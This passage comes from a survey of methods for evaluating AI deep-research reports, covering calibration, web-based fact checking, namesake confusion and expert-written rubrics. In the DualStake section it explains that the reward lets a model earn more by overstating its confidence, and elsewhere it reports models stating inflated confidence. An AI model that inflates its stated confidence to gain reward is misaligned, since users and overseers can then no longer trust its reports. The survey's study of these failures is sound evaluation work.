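| Standard training | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| Standard training, with scores rescaled afterwards | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 |
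| RLCR, an earlier calibration method | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 |

After standard training, the model was right 37% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.518 implies that its stated confidence averaged nearly 90%. Its confidence also barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Rescaling gave the lowest ECE but left the AUC close to chance. The detailed results suggest that it moved nearly every score to around 50%, which is closer to the actual accuracy on average but gives a reader little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. DualStake's scores separate the two better.

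DualStake treats confidence as a bet. During training, the model's reward rises by its stated confidence when an answer is right and falls by the same amount when it is wrong. Confidence below 0.1 counts as 0.1, and confidence above 0.9 counts as 0.9. This encourages the model to separate good answers from bad, but not to state its exact chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.28 and stating 0.9 gives 0.36, so the model gets more reward by overstating its confidence. This may be one reason why a fair amount of calibration error remains.

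Models also gave better calibrated confidence scores when Xu and colleagues asked for them after the last search but before the answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers the possible explanation that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to instead of criticising it. In that study, too, stated confidence was higher than the success rate under all three methods tested. The scores were useful for ranking but not as probabilities.

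Training for calibration can lower accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* reports that its method, MSCR, kept accuracy competitive, but in Xu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was 33.5% with MSCR and 37.0% with standard training.

All of these results come from tasks with short answers. A report can contain dozens of claims, and testing calibration in the same way would require checking whether each one is true. Chin does report that experts judged 92% of the inferred facts that had a confidence of at least 0.8 to be correct, but this figure may be simulated too.

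### Evaluators that search for themselves

Another approach is to let the evaluator search the web itself. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on GPT-5-mini to check 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems. The agent splits each report into parts, picks out statements about such things as numbers, dates and people, and searches the web for evidence on each one. It labels a statement "right" if the evidence supports it, "wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" if there is too little evidence to decide. It checks statements without citations in the same way.

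The team collected the reports between August and November 2025. The last two columns below show the share of correct statements, first among all statements and then excluding the unknowns.

| Average per report | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, of all | Right, without unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
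| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Gemini's and DeepSeek's reports have almost the same share of correct statements, but a Gemini report contains more than three times as many correct statements. It also contains about 20 wrong or unknown statements, compared with six in a DeepSeek report. Wang and colleagues describe Gemini's reports as denser, which is true only when statements are counted per report. DeepSeek made 4.6 checkable statements per 1,000 characters and Gemini made 1.7, since Gemini's reports averaged about 51,800 characters and DeepSeek's 5,500.

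Unknown statements outnumber wrong ones for every system, so the rule for counting them matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues count them against the system, which gives Perplexity 58.9%. Ben Avraham and colleagues leave them out of their factuality score:

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

If the evaluator confirmed 13 of the 20 claims in the Lopez report, found evidence against three and found nothing on the other four, the report would score 13/20, or 65%, under the first rule and 13/16, or 81%, under the second. The first rule unfairly penalizes a report for true claims that are hard to find online, while the second lets an agent make unverifiable claims without lowering its score. Publishing all three counts, as Wang and colleagues do, lets readers apply either rule.

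DREAM's checker picks the 30 most important claims in a report and writes neutral search queries for them. To check a claim that inflation has fallen to 2%, for example, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a search for "inflation dropped to 2%" would favour pages that agree. It then reads the results twice, first for supporting passages and then for opposing ones.

A neutral query can still return several pages that copy the same source. A search for the year Lopez's firm began would probably return the four pages based on the press release. DREAM removes duplicate search results, but the four articles would remain because their wording differs.

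These evaluators don't always agree with people either. Four experts labelled 80 statements for Wang and colleagues, and their verdicts matched the agent's 73% of the time when wrong and unknown were counted as one category. One expert then re-examined 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and sided with the agent in 70% of them. This suggests that the experts missed evidence the agent had found, but the support is fairly weak because the sample is small and another language model helped with the verdicts.

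### Outdated facts and flawed reasoning

Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested whether evaluators notice that a report is out of date. They chose 20 questions whose answers change over time, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and had an agent write three reports on each. One report used current information from December 2025. For the other two, the agent could use only pages from before January 2025 in one case and before January 2024 in the other.

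DREAM's evaluator first researches each query and writes a list of yes-or-no questions about what an up-to-date report should contain. DREAM compared the share of these questions that each report satisfied with two scores from RACE, which rates report quality in DeepResearch Bench.

| Average score | Current | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, key information | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 |
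| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| RACE, insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 |

RACE's comprehensiveness score did not penalise reports that were almost a year old. On a question about the current pope, the score rose from 48.3 for the current report to 53.8 and 55.8 for the older ones, although the pope had changed in 2025. DREAM's score fell from 64 to zero.

The criteria explain most of the difference. For TikTok, RACE's criterion was whether the report gave the deadline for selling the US business, which an old deadline could satisfy. DREAM's criterion required the current deadline of January 23, 2026. Since the evaluator took its questions from current pages, older reports were almost bound to do worse. The test therefore shows the value of up-to-date criteria more than any special skill in the evaluator. Even so, the January 2025 reports scored higher than the current ones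 on two of the 20 questions.

In a separate test of reasoning, the team wrote two reports on each of ten questions, using the same sources. One report was sound, and the other was equally fluent but contained deliberate flaws such as circular arguments, false equivalences and selective evidence. DREAM's evaluator traces a report's argument, looks up outside evidence and deducts points for gaps. It scored the flawed reports about 40% lower on average, while RACE scored them about 9% lower and scored several of them above their sound versions.

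Ten pairs is a small sample, and the same team designed both the flaws and the evaluator. The result still matters for claim-by-claim checking, because an argument can be circular even if every fact in it is true.

### When sources disagree

Some sources disagree only because they describe different years. Suppose five older pages list 900 employees for Lopez's firm and a page from this year lists 1,200. All six may be correct for their dates. But if all six count as sources on the current number of employees, the newest figure has a confidence of 1/6, or 0.17, and InfoMiner would reject it. Comparing only sources about the same year avoids this.

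Chin's contradiction detector treats conflicts over time separately, selecting the most recent information and noting the dates. This works for employee numbers but could fail for the founding date, which does not change. If one of the four copies of the press release appeared last week, this rule would favour 2015 over the register's date. InfoMiner also gives more weight to authoritative sources and to facts with more independent confirmation, but Chin does not explain what happens when these criteria conflict.

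Other disagreements come from definitions. If the founders started work in 2015 and registered the company in 2016, a careful report would give both dates and explain them. In Chin's case study on renewable energy, most of the five contradictions arose because forecasts used different base years. In the chip supply case study, InfoMiner labelled conflicting Chinese and Western accounts by perspective and did not choose between them. A single confidence score would hide these differences, since 0.5 could mean a dispute over definitions, an outdated page or an error.

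*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle conflicting or missing evidence. Each of its 100 tasks requires 64 figures, such as the gross profit per vehicle of eight carmakers. Each reference answer includes a label for whether its sources agree, disagree or provide only one view, and a rating for each source, from official filings down to informal pages. When no authoritative source gives a figure, an agent gets full marks for explaining that the figure is unavailable, half marks for a wide estimate with a method, and nothing for a precise number.

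An eighth of the figures test what Xie and colleagues call calibration, the ability to reconcile sources and hold back when evidence is missing. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine models on these, at 34.2%, and the average was 27.7%. Newer models have come out since, so current agents may do better.

Two annotators also classified 500 failures. In "silent source choice", an agent picks one of several conflicting sources without mentioning the others. This made up 18% of failures among the four best models and 14% among the other five. In "hallucinated precision", an agent gives an exact figure where the evidence supports only a range or no figure at all. This made up 22% of failures among the four best models and 38% among the other five. In one case, Qwen 3.6 Plus took an exact figure from an anonymous blog for something the company does not disclose. Claude Opus 4.7 searched comparable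 sources and answered that the figure was not available.

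## Checking that the facts concern the right subject

Several sources can agree on a fact about Maria Lopez when all of them are about a different Maria Lopez. In the invented report, the two misplaced claims might be that she trained as a surgeon and that she sits on a hospital's ethics committee. Both are true of a surgeon who shares her name. The hospital's website and a local newspaper confirm them, so the claims pass a citation check and InfoMiner's formula gives them a confidence of 1.0. The profile is still false, because readers will conclude that a surgeon runs the battery firm.

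Finding more sources would not expose the mistake, since other pages about the surgeon would contain the same facts. To catch it, someone has to work out who each page is about.

### How InfoMiner filters out namesakes

InfoMiner gives each search result a relevance score from 0 to 1:

relevance = 0.4 × name match + 0.6 × similarity of meaning

InfoMiner discards results that score below 0.5 and later checks each extracted fact against the subject again. Chin does not explain how InfoMiner calculates the two parts of the score, name match and similarity, but the weights alone show a weakness. A page that contains the exact name gets a name match of 1, which contributes 0.4, so it needs only another 0.1 from similarity, while a page that uses a form of the name the filter does not recognise needs the whole 0.5 from similarity.

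| How the page names Lopez | Name match | Lowest similarity that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 1 | 0.17 |
| A form that earns half credit, such as "M. Lopez" | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A form that earns none, such as her name in Chinese characters | 0 | 0.84 |

The filter is therefore least strict with pages about namesakes, because they contain the exact name. A page about the surgeon would probably reach the required similarity of 0.17 just by describing a professional career, while a Chinese article about the right Lopez would need 0.84.

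Raising the threshold to 0.8 might exclude the surgeon, because a page with the exact name would then need a similarity of 0.67. But InfoMiner would lose every page with no name match, however closely it matched the subject, because such a page can't score above 0.6.

A good test of a name matcher needs hard cases of two kinds: different names for the same person, and identical names for different people. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of historical figures from the Mongol world, has 316 test pairs, half with two names for the same person and half with names of different people. Some pairs cross languages or scripts, and others have identical names. The benchmark puts all of a person's names in either the development data or the test data, so a system cannot be tested on people whose aliases it learned during development.

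Chin's evidence for the filter is much weaker. In the Elon Musk case study, the filter removed 12% of the search results, which it classified as being about other people called Musk. Chin does not report how many of those pages were in fact about Elon Musk, or how many pages about other people the filter missed. Elon Musk is also an easy subject, since most pages that mention a Musk are about him.

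Results that pass the filter can still be about the wrong person, and InfoMiner may not rank them lower. Its quality score gives the subject match a total weight of only 0.24, compared with 0.3 for the source's authority, so a government page about the surgeon could outrank a news story about the right Lopez.

### Why "accuracy" is the wrong name

What Chin calls subject matching accuracy is a precision:

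subject matching precision = extracted facts about the right subject / all extracted facts

Accuracy in the usual sense is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to reject something. The difference matters because a filter can reach a high precision by throwing away nearly everything. Imagine that a search turns up 40 facts, 30 about the right Lopez and 10 about namesakes, and that two filters go through them:

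| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Facts kept about the right Lopez | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Facts kept about namesakes | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The strict filter discarded 21 correct facts and the lenient one discarded three, but both had the same precision. Evaluators can detect this loss only if they see what the filter discarded or know what the report should have contained.

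### Scoring the Lopez report

Of the report's 20 distinct claims, 18 concern the right Lopez, so its subject matching precision is 18/20, or 0.90. The system's own filter would give it 20/20, so the evaluator needs a separate way to establish identity, such as having a person open the pages.

Even then, the 0.90 is slightly high. The evaluator can confirm who a claim is about only if a page supports it, and only 12 claims have such a page. Of those 12, ten (0.83) are about the right Lopez. The other eight claims count as correct because nothing shows that they are about someone else, so an invented sales figure for her firm would also count as correct.

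Chin's definition, which is based on whether a fact is relevant to the subject, also combines two faults worth separating. A fact can concern the wrong person, or it can concern the right person but not belong in the report. If three of the 18 claims about the right Lopez described her wedding, 18 of the 20 claims would concern the right person but only 15 would be relevant. An editor can leave the wedding in a business profile without misleading anyone, but has to remove the surgeon's career because it belongs to someone else.

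Facts about related subjects also need a rule. The number of employees at Lopez's firm belongs in her profile even though it is not strictly a fact about her, and the count above treats such facts as correct. It can also be unclear what a name refers to. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models recommend in various trades. Many Irish estate agencies carry their owners' names, and 48% of the Irish answers that looked like people were actually firms. Removing the firms changed which country came first. A model asked for the best car dealer in Warsaw also returned dealers in Warsaw, Indiana, and a program that only counted names would have included them.

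### Checking a biography against one person at a time

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* has a real example of the surgeon problem. Llama-13b-chat, a model from 2023, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of a man in American football (1970). FActScore, which checks each fact separately, gave the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

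The paper's alternative, D-FActScore, checks the facts in groups:

1. A model splits the biography into atomic facts.
2. It groups the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. It links each group to the person in Wikipedia who fits it best.
4. It checks every fact in the group against that person's page only.

D-FActScore is the share of all facts that pass the last step. A biography of the explorer John Hemming included a school and a physics degree that belonged to two other men of that name. Its FActScore was 100%, but its D-FActScore was 71%. A text about two men named Joseph F. Smith scored 87% on both because it described one as a church president and the other as a congressman, so readers could tell them apart.

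For each of the 500 ambiguous names in the paper's dataset, AmbigBio, the model received five short Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and wrote a biography from them. The passages kept their titles, which often included a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the models had some help telling the people apart. Three annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Scores by human annotators | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
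|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each fact correct, but it combined facts about different people as if they were one person. ChatGPT usually described each person separately.

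An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but gave Llama 86.4, eight points more than the annotators did. The gap between Llama's two scores shrank from 16.4 points to 8.9, so the automatic version missed nearly half of the effect it was meant to measure. The models are old, and current ones may well mix people up less often.

With the cited pages as evidence, the Lopez report would have a FActScore of 12/20, or 60%. Its D-FActScore would be 10/20, or 50%, because the pages about the head of the battery firm don't support the two facts about the surgeon.

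A report entirely about the surgeon would still get a full D-FActScore, because all its facts would be linked to her and supported by her pages. That made sense for AmbigBio, where the prompt was only a name and any person with that name was an acceptable subject. But a user who asks about the head of a battery firm has one person in mind, so evaluators also need to check that the report is about that person.

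Linking each group to its best match is also risky when the right person is not in the reference collection. For *Namesakes*, Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 news texts, each mentioning a person, place or organisation that annotators could confuse with at least three entries in a list taken from Wikipedia. In 724 of the texts, the name referred to someone or something not on the list, so a program that always chose the closest entry would have been wrong in all 724. The team selected texts with ambiguous names, so the share of subjects missing from the list is probably lower in ordinary news, but many subjects of research reports have no Wikipedia page either.

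### Five kinds of answer about a shared name

D-FActScore penalises answers that mix facts about namesakes, but it does not show how a model handled the namesakes it found. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) sorts answers into five types. Its dataset has about 36,000 questions containing an ambiguous name, each with documents about several people, places or things that share the name. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930.

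| Type | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives every answer and identifies whom each concerns | Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930 |
| Partial | Gives some of the answers and identifies whom they concern | Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 |
| Ambiguous | Gives one answer without identifying the person | Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 |
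| Merged | Combines answers as if they concerned one person | Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930, and again from 1829 to 1838 |
| None | Gives no answer | |

Llama2-7b produced the merged example, in which the senator returns to office a century before his first term. Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most harmful type. Two people who labelled the same answers agreed well (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and a simple program that searched the text for the names and answers agreed with human labels almost as well (0.83).

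GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% after Lee and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt. All five models in the study did much better when they received only one document, so they could find the facts and mainly had trouble telling the people apart.

For a profile of one person, however, what Lee and colleagues call a partial answer would be ideal. A report on the head of the battery firm, for example, should not include the surgeon's life story. A brief note that other people share the name would help readers who want to check the sources.

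### Sorting pages by person

Evaluators studied the same problem long before language models wrote reports. The Web People Search campaigns, which began in 2007, gave each system about 100 pages from a web search for a person's name. The system had to work out how many people shared the name and group the pages by person. In *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio*, Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2014) describe how two judges produced the correct grouping by working separately and then discussing their disagreements. A page could belong to several groups because, for example, a list of books might include works by different authors with the same name.

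A common way to score such groupings is B-cubed, which *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) credits to Bagga and Baldwin (1998). Momeni and Mayr (2016), in *Evaluating Co-Authorship Networks in Author Name Disambiguation for Common Names*, used it to test a method for sorting publications by author. It gives every page two scores:

- precision, the share of pages in its group that concern the same person
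- recall, the share of that person's pages that are in its group

The final scores are averages over all pages. The following example adapts one from *A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) to eight pages that mention a Maria Lopez. The system has correctly put three pages about a footballer in group A, but it has mixed pages about the other two women together in group B.

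| Pages | Subject | Group | Precision of each page | Recall of each page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Footballer | A | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 4, 5 | Surgeon | B | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| 6, 7, 8 | Head of the battery firm | B | 3/5 | 3/3 |

B-cubed precision is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.70. Recall is 1 because the system kept all the pages about each person together. F1 is 0.82.

An alternative is to count pairs of pages. The system has put 13 pairs together, and in 7 of them both pages concern the same person, so pairwise precision is only 0.54. Mistakes in large groups carry much more weight under this measure because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size.

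Only group B matters for a report on the head of the battery firm, and three of its five pages are about her. This gives a precision of 0.60, which is the page-level version of subject matching precision. The B-cubed figure is higher because it also credits the system for separating out the footballer's pages.

Combining precision and recall into one number can produce odd rankings. In one of the campaigns, a method that put every page in its own group beat many real systems, because many people appeared on only one page and the method grouped those pages correctly. The organisers had given equal weight to keeping different people's pages apart and to keeping each person's pages together. When Amigó and colleagues gave more weight to keeping each person's pages together, the same method came last.

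The right weights depend on who uses the result. Amigó and colleagues note that someone browsing search results can easily skip a few pages about the wrong person, while a company that sells profiles could face a lawsuit for confusing a doctor with a criminal. Research reports are closer to the second case, because the agent has already included the facts about the wrong subject in its sentences.

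None of these scores accounts for how harmful a mistake is. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) rates the risk of confusing people or records by what the agent does with the wrong one. Opening the wrong document is low risk, sending something to the wrong recipient is high risk, and deleting the wrong record is critical. A similar scale for reports could rate attributing a namesake's criminal conviction to the subject as much worse than attributing a namesake's hobby, though both errors lower precision by the same amount.

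### How one wrong match leads to others

Mistaking one person for another tends to cause several errors in a report. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, built an agent that compiles dossiers on medical researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago. It starts with a name, an institution and any known grants, and looks for the researcher's profiles on sites such as ORCID, a registry of researchers. These profiles determine whom the rest of the dossier describes. If one belongs to someone else with the same name, the publications, grants and impact summaries can also be wrong.

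The agent ran in July 2026, and two staff members reviewed 507 of its findings about ten researchers. They did not review publications one by one, because the agent had fetched these automatically for the author it had matched. A wrong match could therefore have added another author's entire list of papers to a dossier without lowering the score for the 507 findings. The team relied on the profile check to prevent this.

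At least one reviewer rejected each of 93 findings. Reviewers could give "wrong person" as a reason, separate from poor sourcing, but the published breakdown lists no rejections under that heading. The most common fault was a weak source (33 findings). Another 16 findings credited researchers with work to which they had contributed too little, and two were irrelevant. The agent also included a wedding announcement, which would not belong in such a dossier even if it concerned the right person.

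The study explains how a wrong profile could ruin a dossier but does not show that this happens often. The agent had the advantage of knowing each researcher's institution from the start, and it found the right profiles about as well as people did. For five researchers, it found 82% of the known profiles, the same as a person searching without AI. For the other five, it found 76%, compared with 85% for a person using a chatbot, mostly because it could not search Google Scholar.

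Language models may also become less careful as they collect material about a subject. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, using records of French companies that had won public contracts. They showed a model one to 16 verified records of a company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. Each record had a name, city and postcode. They checked the answers against official registration numbers, which the models could not see.

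With 16 records instead of one, the rate at which six open models wrongly accepted similarly named companies rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5%, though it also recognised 71% of true matches, up from 11%. The extra records mostly made the models more likely to accept any company as a match, and only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones.

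One wrong record made the model more likely to accept another. The team replaced one of four verified records with a record of a different company, then offered Qwen2.5-32B another record of that wrong company. The model accepted it 55.1% of the time, up from 30.8% when all four records were correct. An agent that had filed one page about the surgeon under the battery executive might likewise accept more pages about the surgeon, although the study tested company records, not web pages about people.

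The number of records made no such difference with Czech and Bulgarian companies, whose records included full addresses, so one record was usually enough to identify the company. For the French records, the best remedy was to require a higher probability before accepting a match, with the threshold set on examples with known answers. Asking the models to be sceptical was unreliable and made two of them accept more false matches.

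A single source about the wrong person can add several facts about that person to a report, so evaluators should report how many sources, as well as how many facts, were about the wrong person. If both facts about the surgeon came from one page, removing that page would correct the Lopez report.

### Requests that fit more than one subject

Sometimes the request does not identify the subject. A user who asks only for "a profile of Maria Lopez" could mean any of the three women, and if the agent chooses the wrong one, even a perfect filter would not help.

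*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents notice ambiguities in a question. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguities, of which 176 are descriptions that fit several people or things. The others involve versions, criteria and factual errors in the question. At each step the agent can search, answer or ask the user. A language model plays the user and gives a clue if the agent asks a good question.

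The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Qwen3.6-Max completed 12.3% and asked a question only about once every 14 tasks, although nearly 95% of its questions were accurate. Tao and colleagues then told the models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. On average, the F1 for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

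The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* also reports that agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded at 93.4% of the benchmark's ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Agents probably search longest when a step is hard, so these results don't prove that extra searching hurts. The benchmark also favors asking, because Tao and colleagues designed every ambiguity so that one clue from the user would resolve it.

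Ambiguity about which person or thing a question refers to was among the hardest kinds to notice. An agent soon finds information that contradicts a factual error in a question, but when several people are named Maria Lopez, the pages about each one are consistent with one another, so the agent sees no reason to stop and check which one is meant.

Evaluators therefore have to identify the subject in the task, unless they are testing whether the agent asks which one is meant. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how widely language models recognise a person or project, adds a short description to every name. A refusal, a fluent biography of the wrong person, and an answer that only repeats or elaborates on the description all score zero. To score, the model has to give a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the prompt. Under the same rule, a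 report would not pass an identity check merely by repeating that Lopez runs a battery firm.

### Checking people criterion by criterion

*PeopleSearchBench* (2026) uses 119 queries in four languages to test products that search for people, such as job candidates or possible customers. A language model splits each query into criteria, 2.7 on average. For example, it splits "Find senior ML engineers at Google in Bay Area" into role, employer and location. For every person a product returns, a judge searches the web and gives each criterion 1 if the person meets it, 0.5 if they partly meet it and 0 otherwise. The person's score is the average of these values.

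Two annotators checked 200 results, and the judge's verdicts on the criteria agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.84. For whether a person qualified overall, the paper reports a kappa of 0.88 with 93% raw agreement. That kappa cannot be right, because with two possible verdicts, 93% agreement allows a kappa of at most 0.86. Agreement was still high despite this error.

| | Overall score out of 100 | False positives |
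|---|---|---|
| Lessie | 65.2 | 8.2% |
| Exa | 55.0 | 18.4% |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 16.8% |
| Juicebox | 45.8 | 24.6% |

The team behind Lessie, the product in first place, helped write the paper. Some safeguards reduce the concern about bias. The judge model was not shown which product had returned a person, three other judge models produced the same ranking, and the team published its code and queries. But the team also chose the queries and the scoring rules. A third of the overall score depends on how useful the returned profiles are, including whether they explain each person's fit, and the paper acknowledges that this may favour products with built-in checks. It also dates the tests to January 2025, which must be a mistake, since the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exist then.

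This benchmark mostly detects results that fail to meet the request, rather than cases of mistaken identity. In one case, the query asked for someone at a financial technology start-up, and Juicebox returned an apparently accurate profile of a product manager at a traditional bank. The judge could itself mistake one person for another if it searched for a common name and accepted evidence about someone else with that name.

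Averaging is also too lenient a test of identity. A person qualifies with a score of 0.5, so an engineer with the right role and location but the wrong company scores 0.67 and qualifies. To use the method on the Lopez report, an evaluator could check each cited page for her name, her firm and dates that fit her career. A page about the surgeon would match on the name and perhaps on the dates. One clear conflict, such as a full-time hospital post while Lopez was running the firm, should be enough to reject the page whatever its average score.

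## Completeness against requirements written by experts

A report can contain only true, well-cited statements about the right Maria Lopez and still leave out how she came to run the firm. To notice the gap, an evaluator needs a list of what the report should contain. Usually, experts write this list before anyone reads the report, a judge model marks each requirement as met, partly met or missed, and a program averages the marks.

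InfoMiner's version gives half credit for partly meeting a requirement:

coverage = (requirements met + 0.5 × requirements partly met) / all requirements

The Lopez report meets six of the expert's ten requirements and partly meets two, so its coverage score is (6 + 1) / 10, or 0.70.

The formula gives Chin's BYD report a score of 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.91, but the table of case studies lists 85%, the share of requirements that InfoMiner fully met. The table also counts only fully met requirements for AI agents (90%) and renewable energy (82%), so Chin seems to have dropped half credit in the case studies. Without half credit, the Lopez report would score 0.60.

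A high coverage score doesn't mean that the content is correct. Suppose one of the ten requirements is Lopez's education, and the report states that she trained as a surgeon, which is true only of another person with the same name. A judge that reads only the report would probably mark the requirement as met.

### Who writes the requirements

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write all the prompts and criteria for their benchmark. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 101 prompts on subjects ranging from history to consumer advice. For each prompt, one person drafted the question and its criteria, a second sent them back until they were good enough, and a third made final changes. The work produced 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours, or over an hour per criterion, although some of that time presumably went into the prompts.

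One prompt is the question of whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report earns credit for covering at least five areas of society and for mentioning a law or regulation, and it loses credit for sweeping, uncited statements about mental health. About 39% of the criteria are implicit, meaning they cover information that isn't requested in the prompt but that a well-informed reader would expect. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. Implicit criteria accounted for nearly half of the failures in a typical task.

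The "experts" were people with a strong background in science or engineering and experience designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew, but were not necessarily specialists in them. A historian might therefore have set different requirements for a report on a historical conflict.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, uses criteria written by 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Its 100 tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's research agent in September and October 2025. The team sampled requests whose users had been unhappy with an answer, then had a language model remove personal details and make the tasks broader and more precise. For example, a loose query about the market for industrial automation became a four-part assignment on Saudi Arabia, with the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers among the things to report.

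A specialist then spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting each rubric with a language model, and a second specialist reviewed it. The team sent about 45% of tasks back for revision because Perplexity's own agent scored above 90% on them. The final rubrics contain 3,934 criteria, about half of them on specific facts. Because the team kept revising tasks until they were hard enough, a score of 70% partly reflects the difficulty the team chose.

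DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to DeepResearch Bench, takes its requirements from existing investigative articles by experts. According to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), the benchmark has 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks. A program extracted criteria from the articles, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, or about two and a half minutes per criterion.

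To pass one of these criteria, a report must contain the required fact or inference, and any numbers must match. The benchmark blocks the original article as a source because an agent might find it and copy from it. If a sentence that would satisfy a criterion cites that article, the report scores −1 on that criterion.

### How much one expert's report leaves out

Two experts writing about the same subject might choose to include different things. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions. It sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and create value. A language model then listed the questions each report answered and matched similar questions across reports of the same type.

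For oil and gas producers, 14 of 21 reports considered what gives the company an advantage over its competitors and whether the advantage can last. A complete answer has to deliver three results:

- it names the advantage and gives figures that a reader can check
- it compares the company with named competitors on the same measures
- it explains what could preserve or erode the advantage

Each result has several yes-or-no checkpoints, and its score is the share of them that the report passes. A report that compares the company with an industry average instead of named competitors gets zero for the comparison. The program averages the result scores for each question, then averages the question scores. Questions that only a minority of the expert reports addressed count double, because the team considered them a better test of depth.

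For a typical type, the average expert report covered 54% of the questions. Differences in purpose explain some of this shortfall, since reports that introduce a company covered 73% and reviews of past results covered 33%. Three randomly chosen reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%.

The choice of expert report also affected how the agents ranked. The team rescored ten agents using only the questions that appeared in the one report behind each task. The average score rose by 10.5 points, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the ranking based on all the questions. Removing the same number of questions at random raised scores by only 1.2 points and gave a correlation of 0.81.

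This is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark that takes a task's requirements from one article, but it does not prove that the longer list is better. The team wrote each task from the topic of its source report, so the questions in that report may fit the task best.

### Letting models write the list

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to create criteria without having experts write them. They took 104 questions from users of a Chinese financial research service and collected reports on each question from ten products. Language models read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria.

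Two filters removed most of these criteria. In the consistency filter, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each marked all ten reports against a criterion, and the team kept it only if the three models agreed on every report. This left 3,687 criteria. The discrimination filter then removed criteria that every report passed or every report failed, which left 2,600.

The discrimination filter removed 1,087 criteria, 1,056 of which all ten reports had passed. Removing the 1,087 criteria lowered every score but did not change the ranking. Kimi, the best product, fell from 70.0% to 58.6% although its reports were the same, and Perplexity, the worst, fell from 44.3% to 22.2%.

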